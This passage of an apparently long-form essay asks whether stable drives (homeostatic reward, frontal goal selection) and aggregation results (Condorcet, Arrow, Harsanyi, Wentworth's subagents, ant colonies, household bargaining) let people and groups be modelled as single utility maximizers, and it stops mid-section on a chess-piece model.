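Suppose the set point h* for energy is 10 and a man's level h is 6, so his drive is (10 − 6)² = 16. The reward of a meal is the amount by which it lowers his drive. A meal of 2 units raises his level to 8 and lowers his drive to 4, for a reward of 12. A second 2-unit meal takes him to 10 and lowers his drive to 0, for a reward of 4. A third takes him past the set point to 12 and raises his drive to 4, for a reward of −4. The same rule therefore gives the same meal a different reward depending on his energy level.

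Keramati and Gutkin combine several needs in one formula:

$$D = \left( \sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n \right)^{1/m}$$

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is again the squared distance. If the man is also 4 units short of water, his drive is √(256 + 256) ≈ 22.6 before the first meal and √(16 + 256) ≈ 16.5 after it, so the meal's reward is about 6 instead of 12. The model predicts that thirst makes food less attractive, and thirsty rats do eat less.

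Someone might try to collect extra reward by starving himself in order to enjoy the meal. The model rules this out. If the man lets his level fall from 10 to 6, he loses 16, and when he eats his way back he gains 16. If he also discounts later rewards by 10 per cent, the gain is worth only 14.4, so he ends up worse off. Keramati and Gutkin prove a general version of this. If γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks each later reward, then

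$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so an animal can collect more reward only by keeping later drives small. An animal that maximizes this reward therefore also keeps its body stable.

This is one of the best cases for the optimizer model, because the modeller can measure hunger before predicting the choice. It also partly answers the objection by Vamplew and colleagues that the value of food keeps changing. But set points are less fixed than the 10 in the example. Steffen and colleagues prefer allostasis, in which the brain predicts what the body will need and adjusts in advance. In 2015 Yiming Chen, Zachary Knight and colleagues found that AgRP neurons become less active within seconds when a hungry mouse detects food, before it has eaten anything. Keramati and Gutkin's model includes some prediction, since the animal estimates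 from the taste how much good a meal will do. It is harder to choose a set point for respect or beauty, and unless a modeller can measure one, the formula doesn't extend to the doctor's choice of career.

### How the frontal cortex selects a goal

In O'Reilly and colleagues' account, drives have less direct control. They distinguish a drive from a goal, which they define as a representation that links an outcome the person cares about, a way to judge progress toward it, and a plan of action. Hunger may lead someone to adopt the goal of eating, but she can also ignore the hunger while busy with something else. Adopting a goal is a separate step, which they assign mainly to the lower and inner parts of the frontal cortex, together with deeper regions that evaluate outcomes.

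O'Reilly and colleagues also think that the goals in control at any moment are short-term, lasting from hours to perhaps a few days. A more distant aim affects behaviour only when it leads to one of these goals, as when the doctor's wish to become a painter leads her to try to finish a canvas by Sunday. Having no active goal is unpleasant, according to them, so people soon find another. People also give up plans far more readily than goals. If the gallery is closed, the doctor tries a different gallery before she considers giving up painting.

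Byrnes and O'Reilly's group disagree less than it may seem, since both start from innate rewards and end with explicit goals. In Byrnes's account, the inherited circuits keep judging each thought as it comes up, whereas in O'Reilly and colleagues' account, people compare options less carefully once they have committed to a goal.

Research on people supports this effect of commitment. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, a review, cites a study by Eleanor Holton, Nils Kolling and colleagues in which participants built up progress toward a goal and could abandon it for a better one. Participants persisted too long, and they became less sensitive to the value of the alternatives while they pursued a goal. The study included 30 people in a brain scanner and 26 patients with brain damage. Those with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal cortex were less committed and scored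 better. This persistence fits the optimizer model poorly over an afternoon, because the participants gave up points they wanted, but it may benefit people over a lifetime.

### Whether stable drives make a stable utility function

The case for the inference is that drives are few compared with the things people want, nearly universal, and lasting. An observer who knows nothing about a stranger's life can predict that she will want water after running ten miles on a hot day. The doctor at 35 still had the drives she had at 25. If painting had begun to bring her more praise and variety than medicine, the same innate rewards could have led to a new goal. In the earlier example, new information similarly led to a new goal by changing her chance of selling while her utilities stayed fixed.

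People may have many drives, however. Byrnes's examples for people include hunger, pain, disgust, awe, serenity, fear of spiders, love, guilt, loyalty and a sense of justice. A utility function with a term for each is flexible enough to fit most things a person might do.

A drive also determines what feels rewarding, but it doesn't by itself determine what a person aims at. A liking for sugar can make one child long for layer cake and another for mangoes. Someone who phones a bakery to order a cake wants the cake, and might well refuse a pill that produced the same signals in her medulla. People's aims can differ from what their drives reward, much as the drives themselves can differ from genetic fitness. An observer who knows what a person finds rewarding can't infer her aims without also knowing what she has experienced.

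Drives also conflict. *Balancing acts*, a 2026 review, describes how an animal has to overcome anxiety to look for food, or resist hunger when it has a chance to mate. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024), Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues write that the hypothalamus contains separate circuits, each directed at a single goal, such as feeding, drinking or mating. They compare the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, to a parliament that settles disputes among goals.

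Conflict alone doesn't rule out the optimizer model, since people with one utility function also have to make trade-offs. But the model does require those trade-offs to follow a stable rule, and some evidence suggests that they do, at least in rodents. Barbano, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced a pathway from the hypothalamus that gives defence priority over eating (*Lateral hypothalamic glutamatergic inputs to VTA glutamatergic neurons mediate prioritization of innate defensive behavior*). The finding that hunger reduces the dopamine response to other rewards also supports this. Someone who knows how hungry and how frightened a mouse is can make a good guess about what it will do next.

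It is hard to guess a person's goals from their drives, because the same drives support very different lives. A monk gets up at midnight to pray, eats little and stays celibate. A trader works eighty hours a week for a bonus. In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in a dispute over their status. The first to die, Bobby Sands, lived for 66 days without food. By Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the reward for eating grew with every day he refused. Hunger pangs often fade after the first few days of a fast, which makes his refusal somewhat less surprising, but he still had to get through those days. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues note that humans adopt a "dizzying diversity of goals" and make up new ones when they can't achieve the old.

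### Social drives and curiosity

A defender of the optimizer model can reply that this list of drives is too short. People also have innate drives for company, approval and new information, and these could outweigh hunger. The monk may want the respect of his order, and the trader the respect of other traders. On Byrnes's account, the striker's devotion to his cause must be rewarding in some way, or the thought of it would not have lasted. Both sides of his conflict therefore draw on innate rewards, so it is a mistake to describe the conflict as one between reason and drives.

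There is fair evidence that such drives exist. Newborn babies turn toward patterns that resemble faces before they could have learned that faces matter. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues reported two groups of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus, one active while a mouse is isolated and the other when it meets companions again. These neurons seem to regulate the need for company roughly as other cells regulate hunger. Byrnes adds that high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social instincts although they think well, so these instincts are probably separate from general intelligence. If he is right, people don't all share the same drives.

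Some of the clearest evidence for curiosity comes from a 1953 experiment in which Robert Butler shut rhesus monkeys in a box with two small doors of different colours. A monkey that pushed the right door could look out at the laboratory for 30 seconds. The monkeys learned which colour to choose and kept choosing it, although the view was their only reward. Research on machines provides indirect support. Programs that learned only from points made almost no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the first points come after a long series of correct moves. They improved greatly when researchers also rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar scenes.

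Byrnes points out that adults who have found new information useful may keep seeking it as a means to other ends, so their curiosity needn't come from an innate drive. He thinks an innate drive is needed mainly early on, when a learner doesn't yet know what is useful, and he puts a question mark beside curiosity in his table.

The evidence is much weaker for the claim that these drives explain why one man becomes a monk and another a trader. Researchers can switch on a mouse's hunger with a beam of light and measure how much it eats. Nobody has found the circuits behind loyalty or the love of status in people, and Byrnes doesn't expect each such trait to have its own circuit. Explanations based on these drives are also too easy to construct afterwards. If the monk stays, we can say he wants his brothers' approval, and if he leaves, we can say he was curious about the outside world.

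An explanation of a hunger strike that appeals to the hypothalamus could be used to make predictions. If loyalty to his comrades keeps a striker going, he should be more likely to eat when they call off the strike than when the prison improves the food, and less likely to begin a strike that nobody will hear about. Both predictions seem right, and they wouldn't follow from hunger alone. But a friend would make the same predictions from what the striker said he wanted, without knowing anything about his hypothalamus.

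## When a group of goal-pursuers has a goal of its own

On the mixed view, a group may have no goals of its own even if every member has goals and pursues them well. Economists and philosophers have worked out when members' preferences combine into a group preference, and their theorems support the mixed view for some groups but not for others.

### Condorcet's cycle

Three partners in a medical practice have enough money for only one of three things: a scanner, an extra nurse or a garden for patients. Each partner has a clear ranking of the three.

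| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Scanner | Nurse | Garden |
| Ben | Nurse | Garden | Scanner |
| Cara | Garden | Scanner | Nurse |

They vote on two options at a time. The scanner beats the nurse because Ana and Cara prefer the scanner. The nurse beats the garden because Ana and Ben prefer the nurse. A consistent ranking for the practice would therefore put the scanner above the garden, but the garden beats the scanner because Ben and Cara prefer the garden. Whatever the partners buy, a majority would rather have bought something else. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this cycle in 1785.

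A money pump can therefore work on the practice although it wouldn't work on any of the partners. Suppose they have ordered the scanner, and a dealer offers to exchange the order for a garden if they pay him €300. Ben and Cara vote to accept, outvoting Ana. Next, Ana and Ben vote to pay €300 to exchange the garden for a nurse, and then Ana and Cara vote to pay €300 to go back to the scanner. Each partner has voted for two of the three exchanges, and if they share the payments equally, each is €300 poorer.

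The order of the votes also determines what they buy. If they start with the scanner against the nurse and then put the winner against the garden, they get the garden. If they start with the nurse against the garden, they get the scanner. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so an observer needs to know the voting order to predict the purchase, whatever ranking they attribute to the practice.

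Cycles may not be common. Three people can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and only 12, or about 6 per cent, produce a cycle. If a very large number of voters rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is about 9 per cent. Real voters don't rank options at random, and often agree enough to avoid cycles.

### Arrow's theorem

The partners might hope that some other rule would always give them a consistent ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow, then still a graduate student, asked which rules could do this. He set out five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their modern form. In plain words, they are:

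1. The rule works whatever rankings the members have.
2. It always gives the group a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
3. If every member prefers one option to another, the group does too.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a member whose preferences the group always adopts.
5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Majority voting on pairs meets every condition except 2. Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule meets all five.

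This means no general method can turn people's rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting all the conditions. A particular group may still have a consistent ranking, and it can get one in several ways if it gives up one of the conditions.

Condition 1 is unnecessary when members see the options in a similar way. Suppose the partners are choosing a closing time. Ana wants to close at five and likes each later time less. Ben wants eight and likes each earlier time less. Cara prefers six, then eight, then five. Six o'clock beats both alternatives, and eight beats five, so there is no cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that there is never a cycle if the number of voters is odd, the options lie along one line, and each voter likes options less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. The middle voter's favourite wins. An observer can then treat the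 practice as a single agent that wants to close at six, and correctly predict that it would reject seven. There is some evidence that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to this pattern.

Other groups give up condition 5. In a Borda count, each voter gives four points to her favourite of four candidates, three to the next, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. A Borda count always produces a ranking, but to predict how the group will rank two candidates, an observer also has to know how its members rank the other candidates.

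Arrow also restricted the rule to rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Sen later showed that measuring strength of preference for each person separately doesn't remove the problem. The measurements also have to be comparable between people, so that we can compare what Ben would gain from a nurse with what Cara would lose.

### Why a market need not behave like one buyer

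Economists have often described all the buyers in a market as if they were one person with one utility function. An example with two buyers shows what can go wrong. Dina and Emil each spend €100 a month on paint and canvases, at the prices the doctor faced in the earlier example.

| | March: paint €5, canvas €10 | April: paint €10, canvas €5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dina | 0 tubes, 10 canvases | 6 tubes, 8 canvases |
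| Emil | 8 tubes, 6 canvases | 10 tubes, 0 canvases |
| Together | 8 tubes, 16 canvases | 16 tubes, 8 canvases |

Dina and Emil both pass the revealed preference test. In March, Dina could not have afforded the basket she chose in April, which would have cost €110, and in April, Emil could not have afforded his basket from March. Suppose an economist sees only their combined purchases. These cost €200 each month, but in either month the pair could have bought the other month's combined basket for €160. A single shopper who made these purchases would have contradicted herself, with a consistency score of 0.80. Dina's and Emil's choices each fit some utility function, but no utility function that always ranks having more above having less fits their combined purchases.

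In the 1970s three economists showed how far this can go. They studied excess demand, which is the amount of a good that people want to buy at given prices minus the amount on offer. Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, showed that within some range of prices, the excess demand for a good can follow any polynomial curve, even if every individual maximizes utility. According to Tohmé (2006), in *Rolf Mantel and the Computability of General Equilibria*, further papers by Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gerard Debreu then established that total excess demand has to satisfy only three general conditions:

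- It is continuous, so a tiny change in prices doesn't make it jump.
- It stays the same if all prices double, since people who earn twice as much and pay twice as much can buy what they bought before.
- It obeys Walras's law, meaning that its total value over all goods is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.

A standard textbook sums up what remains as "anything goes". A market can have several sets of prices at which supply equals demand, and demand for a good can rise and fall repeatedly as its price goes up. Mantel came to the problem through a planning system he programmed for the Argentine government in 1971. He concluded that prices don't contain all the information a planner needs, because quite different groups of people could produce the same totals.

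In *The Aggregate Excess Demand Function and Other Aggregation Procedures*, Saari extended the result to markets where only some of the goods are for sale, and proved a related theorem about elections with different sets of candidates. Alan Kirman and a colleague found in 1986 that the original result holds even if people have the same preferences and differ only in what they own. So economists can't avoid the result by assuming that people are much alike.

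The theorem shows that strange curves are possible. In the proofs, the mathematician can choose people who produce one, but the buyers in a real market may combine to produce a much more regular curve. Modelling a market as a single buyer therefore needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that individual buyers are consistent. The theorem doesn't rule out such models or show that markets are unpredictable.

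The economist W. M. Gorman had already worked out when the model is exactly right. Write the amount of a good that person *i* buys as

$$x_i = a_i(p) + b(p)\, m_i$$

where *p* stands for prices and *m* for the person's income. The first term can differ from person to person, but *b*, the amount of the good that an extra euro of income buys, must be the same for everyone, rich or poor. Adding up over people then gives a total that depends only on prices and total income, as it would for one buyer. Suppose instead that a poor family spends 40 cents of an extra euro on food and a rich one spends 10. If the government moves €100 from the rich family to the poor one, their combined spending on food rises by €40 − €10 = €30. A single buyer with the same total income and the same prices would have no reason to change anything.

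Real households don't seem to meet the condition. Cherchye, Crawford and De Rock tested it on a panel of Spanish households and found strong evidence against replacing them with even a limited set of representative buyers. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that similarly strong restrictions apply if the representative must have the same general kind of preferences as the people it represents.

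Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that the common practice of using a representative buyer in models of whole economies is unjustified and usually misleading. He pointed out that even if a representative buyer fits past data, it may respond to a new tax differently from the population it replaces. It may even prefer a policy that everyone in the population thinks is worse. A government that judged people's welfare by the representative's utility could then harm everyone while its model showed an improvement.

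### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi approached the problem from the other direction in 1955. He asked what the goal of a group would have to look like if it had one. He assumed that every member satisfies the expected utility axioms and that the group satisfies them too. He also assumed that if all the members are indifferent between two options, so is the group. He proved that the group must then be maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

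$$U_{\text{group}} = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + \dots + w_n u_n$$

Because the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utility can depend on an option only through their utilities. Because the group and its members all value a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, the group's utility must change linearly with each member's. To rule out negative weights, the group must also prefer one option to another whenever some members do and none prefers the alternative.

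The three partners could use this to escape from their cycle. Suppose they express the strength of their preferences as follows.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Sum with equal weights | Sum if Ben counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 10 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 19 |
| Nurse | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 26 |
| Garden | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 18 |

With equal weights, the practice prefers the scanner, then the nurse, then the garden. Its preferences no longer form a cycle, but it has to overrule Ben and Cara, who both prefer the garden to the scanner. If Ben counts double, the nurse comes first. The partners can't work out how much Ben should count from his preferences, because doubling all his numbers expresses the same preferences on another scale. They have to get the weights from somewhere else, such as a partnership agreement or a view about fairness.

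The economist Peter Diamond challenged Harsanyi's assumptions in 1967, arguing that a group may reasonably care about how it decides. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney and would benefit equally. If the group gives their welfare equal weight, giving the kidney to one of them has the same value as tossing a coin for it. Many people would prefer the coin because it gives both patients a chance, but a group with that preference violates the independence axiom.

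Unanimity is also less compelling when people have different beliefs. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each is sure he will win. They agree to fight only because at least one of them is wrong, and a group that considered their beliefs together might sensibly refuse to let them. Later economists found that when members disagree about probabilities as well as values, a group generally can't both satisfy the expected utility axioms and respect every unanimous preference unless one member dominates.

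Harsanyi showed what a coherent group goal looks like, but assumed the coherence instead of explaining how a group gets it. An observer can still test the formula against a group by estimating the weights from some of its past decisions and using them to predict the rest. If she has to change the weights after every decision, she is doing what Goertzel compares to adding epicycles.

### Three judges and a group agent

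A group that acts on a goal also needs beliefs about its situation, and majority voting can make those beliefs inconsistent too. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in courts in 1986. Suppose a woman sues a builder, and three judges hear the case. By law, he is liable only if the two had a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break its terms? | Is he liable? |
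|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority would hold that the builder had a contract, that he broke it, that anyone who does so is liable, and that he isn't liable. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that any procedure, not just majority voting, will sometimes give an inconsistent or incomplete set of answers if it treats all judges and all questions alike and accepts whatever consistent opinions the judges hold.

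In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that groups can still be agents. For them, an agent has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. A court can meet this standard if it stops deciding every question by majority. It might vote only on whether there was a contract and whether the builder breached it, then derive the verdict from the majority's answers. The builder is then liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. The court could instead vote on liability alone and find for the builder, but it would then have no agreed reasons to guide a later case.

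A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose that liability also required the woman to have lost money, and that each judge rejected a different one of the three findings. Every finding would pass by two votes to one, so the court would hold the builder liable, although no judge thought he was. List and Pettit take such cases to show that an observer can't work out a group's attitude on a question just from its members' attitudes on that question. The observer also needs to know how the group fits its decisions together.

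This can make a group model more useful than a model of the members. A lawyer who brings a similar case next year will probably predict the ruling better by assuming that the court stands by its earlier findings than by counting how many judges privately agree with her. But her prediction holds only while the judges respect the procedure. If Judge 2 cares more about the verdict than about the reasons, he can vote that there was no contract, and the court will find the builder not liable. A critic can therefore explain everything the court does as three people following a rule, without treating the court as an agent. List and Pettit can reply that this explanation has to include the rule and the court's earlier decisions, which are most of what they mean by the group's attitudes. A market has no such procedure for making its parts agree, so their argument doesn't imply that a market has goals.

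### A committee in which everyone has a veto

A group can also be safe from money pumps without having one utility function. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee choosing a pizza, which changes its order only if every member agrees. One of its two members cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. The first vetoes exchanging pepperoni for mushrooms and the second vetoes the reverse, but they would both accept a pizza with both toppings.

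The committee's preferences are incomplete because it has no preference between pepperoni and mushrooms but isn't indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would accept an exchange in either direction, whereas the committee keeps whichever it has. Nobody can make it lose money through a cycle of trades, because every member would have to approve each trade, including its price, and they would all have to be better off at the end with the same pizza and less money.

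John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues that markets are like this. Traders accept deals that benefit them, but they never collectively decide to redistribute wealth among themselves. Suppose cautious investors got rich in one market and gamblers got rich in another. Even if prices in the two markets are the same today, the markets may respond differently to an offer of the same risky bond. A market's apparent preferences therefore depend on its history. Wentworth links this to economists' doubts about the representative agent, although economists usually use that phrase for the narrower question of whether total demand looks like one buyer's demand. He adds that any consistent but incomplete preferences over a finite number of options can be represented by a committee of this kind.

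Allan Gibbard had derived a similar arrangement in 1969 by relaxing one condition of Arrow's theorem. He required only the group's strict preferences to be transitive, not its indifference. If Arrow's other conditions hold, the group must contain what he called a liberum veto oligarchy, a set of members who prevail when they agree and can each block any group preference that goes against their own. Wentworth's committee is an oligarchy that includes every member, while a dictatorship, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is an oligarchy of one.

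The main reply came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it changed Wentworth's mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) explain it using an example in which John and David have to share a pizza. The numbers are their utilities.

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

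John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With their vetoes, they keep what they have, and John's expected utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they sign a contract beforehand giving up those vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni instead, which raises John's expected utility to 2 and David's to 2.5. The pair now ranks the toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, and one utility function can represent that ranking.

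The plain contract fails if, for example, the chance of the mushroom case is only one in four. David's expected utility would then fall from 2.5 to 2.25, because he would give up anchovy too often. John and David can fix this by holding a lottery when they sign the contract, with a one-in-three chance that David loses his veto. They then get anchovy as often as they would without a contract, and their one-in-four chance of mushroom becomes a one-in-four chance of pepperoni. This raises John's expected utility from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

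Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of maximizers has a reason to turn itself into a single maximizer. They challenge economists who think markets have no representative agent to explain why nobody has grown rich by arranging the missing contracts. One answer is that contracts are expensive to write and enforce, especially among millions of people. Another comes from Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, who proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only what the item is worth to them, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument assumes John and David expect the same offers. It also treats them as short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract.

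An agent that looks ahead may not need to complete its preferences. If it knows that someone will later offer pepperoni for anchovy, it can accept the anchovy for now without adopting any general ranking of anchovy against the other two. This would be harder for two people than for one, because John has to trust David not to stop at anchovy. Incomplete preferences can therefore survive for a long time in a far-sighted agent that loses nothing by having them, or in a group that can't make binding deals. But where members can make such deals easily, the reply gives a good reason to expect the group to become more like a single agent.

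### Minds made of parts

In these theorems, a member of a group can be anything that ranks options, including a person, a drive, a moral value or one of the processes in Minsky's picture of the mind. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Each candidate was better than one rival on two of the three qualities and worse than the other rival on two. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences. May explained the cycle as the result of a kind of majority vote among the three qualities, which is Condorcet's paradox within one person.

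The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying Arrow's theorem to a person who is weighing moral values. A voter can change her mind, but a value such as honesty can rank a given set of actions in only one way. A person's rule for combining her values therefore doesn't have to meet condition 1, which requires it to work for every possible set of rankings. This objection is good for moral values but weaker for drives, because a drive's ranking can change. The rats that shrank from salt wanted it once their bodies lacked sodium, so their ranking reversed overnight.

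Wentworth suggested in *Why Subagents?* that humans behave roughly like a committee of maximizers. He bet that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several negotiating maximizers rather than one. If he is right, the later argument about contracts also applies within a person, and the parts of a mind have a reason to settle their differences.

A defender of the mixed view therefore can't rely on Arrow, or on the results about markets, to distinguish sharply between people and societies. If those results showed that no society could have a goal, they would show the same for any person made of parts with conflicting goals. She has to argue instead that the parts of a person usually meet the conditions for a shared goal better than the members of a society do. There is a fair case for this. The parts share most of their information, so there is less room for the conflicting beliefs that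 create problems for Harsanyi's argument. The region at the front of the brain that compares the value of different options may provide a rough common scale. The parts also can't leave, so the result affects all of them.

But some people meet the conditions worse than some groups do. A man who plans to wait for €60 but takes €50 when the day comes has no easy way to make his later self stick to the plan. A couple, by contrast, can put the same money into a joint account that requires both signatures to withdraw it.

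## What ant colonies, firms, markets and planetary systems do

Theorems can show when a group could have a goal of its own, but finding out whether treating an actual group that way improves predictions takes observation. *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue about AI alignment, offers quick judgements on three cases. An ant colony may be easier to predict as an agent that wants to grow and to protect its queen than from the interactions of individual ants. A corporation is also often worth treating as an agent, but a random crowd is easier to predict from its members and the physics of crowding. Biologists and economists have tested judgements like these on several kinds of group.

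### Ant colonies

*Temnothorax* ants live in hollow acorns, rotten twigs and cracks in rock, and a colony has to move when its home breaks. Colonies prefer dark nests with small entrances. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment in which researchers offered 26 colonies a choice between nest A, which was darker, and nest B, which had a smaller entrance. The colonies split about equally. The researchers then added a decoy that resembled B but was even brighter inside. Such a decoy often leads people and animals to favour the option it resembles, because that option looks better by comparison, but it did not affect the colonies' choices.

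*Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) compared how isolated ants and whole colonies chose between two nests. The isolated ants switched their preference after experiencing an unattractive decoy, while the colonies' preference stayed consistent with or without it.

A colony can do this because hardly any of its ants compare nests. According to *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants*, a scout that finds a suitable site goes home and leads another ant to it, and that ant judges the site for itself before recruiting others. Ants recruit faster to better sites. Once enough of them are inside a nest, they stop leading nestmates one at a time and start carrying them, which is much quicker.

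Suppose the number of ants doubles every 10 minutes at a good site and every 15 minutes at a poor one. Starting from one ant each, the good site has 64 ants after an hour and the poor one has 16. If the ants start carrying when 20 are present, they start at the good site after about 43 minutes, when the poor site has about seven ants. A decoy may attract a few scouts, but it doesn't change how an ant that has seen only nest B judges that nest.

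The scouts' judgments can be crude. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model that reproduces how colonies choose, even though each ant only accepts or rejects the nest it is in. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, show that a yes or no from each ant is enough if the ants have different standards. If ten ants require a quality of at least 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, seven accept a nest of quality 7 and four accept a nest of quality 4, so the better nest gets more support.

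Decision times provide further evidence that colonies and lone ants choose differently. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, found that lone ants took longer to move when they had two nests to choose from than when they had one, as we would expect if the ants were comparing the nests. Colonies moved faster with two nests. This makes sense if a colony moves to whichever nest gathers enough ants first. For example, if one nest is equally likely to take 60 or 120 minutes, the average is 90. With two such nests, the colony waits 120 minutes only if both are slow, so the average falls to 75.

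This process also makes mistakes that a single well-informed chooser would avoid. Phys.org's *Field study shows group decision making not always* (2013) reports that when two nests were nearly alike, colonies chose the better one more often than lone ants did, but when one was clearly better, colonies chose it less often. Recruitment amplifies a small advantage, but it can also commit a colony to a poor nest that gained early support by chance.

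In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) use a mathematical model to argue that any group that decides by positive feedback can choose inconsistently if the feedback is strong enough. The best feedback strength depends on the number of options, so a group suited to choosing among four may choose badly between two. They use this to explain why slime moulds, whose strong feedback leads them to quickly build thick tubes to one food source, change their preferences when researchers add another source, while these ants, whose feedback is weaker, don't.

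Colonies can also learn. ASU News' *ASU scientists discover that ants, like humans, can change their priorities* covers research by Sasaki and Pratt in which colonies gave more weight to a nest feature after it had helped them choose. A goal model of a colony must therefore let these weights change with experience, as a model of the doctor must.

A simple goal model, in which the colony wants a dark nest with a small entrance, predicts most of its choices and does better than a model based on what a lone ant prefers. A model of how scouts recruit predicts more, including the errors and the timing, but the modeller has to know the scouts' rules. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to lone ants because, as Sasaki and colleagues point out, a worker rarely has to choose a nest without her colony. Workers pass on their genes mostly by helping the queen rather than by reproducing, so natural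 selection has had a long time to fit their rules together, and few human groups have gone through a comparable process.

### Couples and small groups

If a couple spends money as one person would, as economists used to assume, which of them receives it shouldn't affect what they buy. In the late 1970s the British government replaced a tax allowance for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a benefit paid to mothers. The economists Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found that families then spent more on women's and children's clothes relative to men's. Julie Hotchkiss later found a similar shift toward women's clothes among couples without children, who didn't receive the benefit, so something else may explain part of the change.

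Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori tested the same assumption with prices, using data from Canada. For a single utility maximizer, a €1 rise in the price of wine changes purchases of clothes by exactly as much as a €1 rise in the price of clothes changes purchases of wine, after compensation for the lost purchasing power. Single people passed this test and couples failed it. But the couples' purchases did fit a weaker model, in which they maximize

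$$U_{\text{couple}} = \mu\, u_A + (1-\mu)\, u_B$$

Here u_A and u_B are the partners' utilities and μ is partner A's influence, which may change with prices and each partner's income. If μ never changed, the couple would have a group goal of the kind Harsanyi described. Because it does change, they behave like two people who bargain efficiently, and an observer who knows only their total income will fail to predict some of their choices.

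Some families don't bargain efficiently. Christopher Udry studied farming households in Burkina Faso in which husbands and wives control separate plots. Wives' plots yielded about 30 per cent less than husbands' plots planted with the same crop in the same year, largely because families used more labour and manure on the husbands' plots. Udry estimated that households could have grown about 6 per cent more by spreading labour and manure more evenly. A household pursuing any single goal that favoured a larger harvest would have done so.

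Groups may also differ in how well they pursue a goal that someone else sets. In 2010 Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues gave tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and dividing limited resources to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores. This factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence. It was more closely related to how well members read emotions in other people's eyes and how evenly they took turns to speak.

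Other researchers disputed this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran similar experiments in 2017 and found that the members' own intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and doubted that it contained a general factor, suggesting that groups making little effort could have produced the pattern. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. They reported that how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did.

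The general factor now has a fair amount of support, but the members' skill probably matters more than the 2010 results suggested. Either way, the factor measures ability, because the experimenters chose the tasks, and a group could score highly without having any goals beyond them.

### Chess pieces that move themselves

Kofman, Campitelli and Levin (2025), in *Chess as a Model of Collective Intelligence*, replaced the chess player with pieces that each act for themselves. Each piece sees only the squares around it, keeps no record of earlier positions and looks just one move ahead. It is programmed to capture valuable enemy pieces and avoid capture, and its drive to capture grows the longer it goes without doing so. Pieces share the locations of important enemies they have seen. On each turn, the program moves the piece whose drive to move is strongest.

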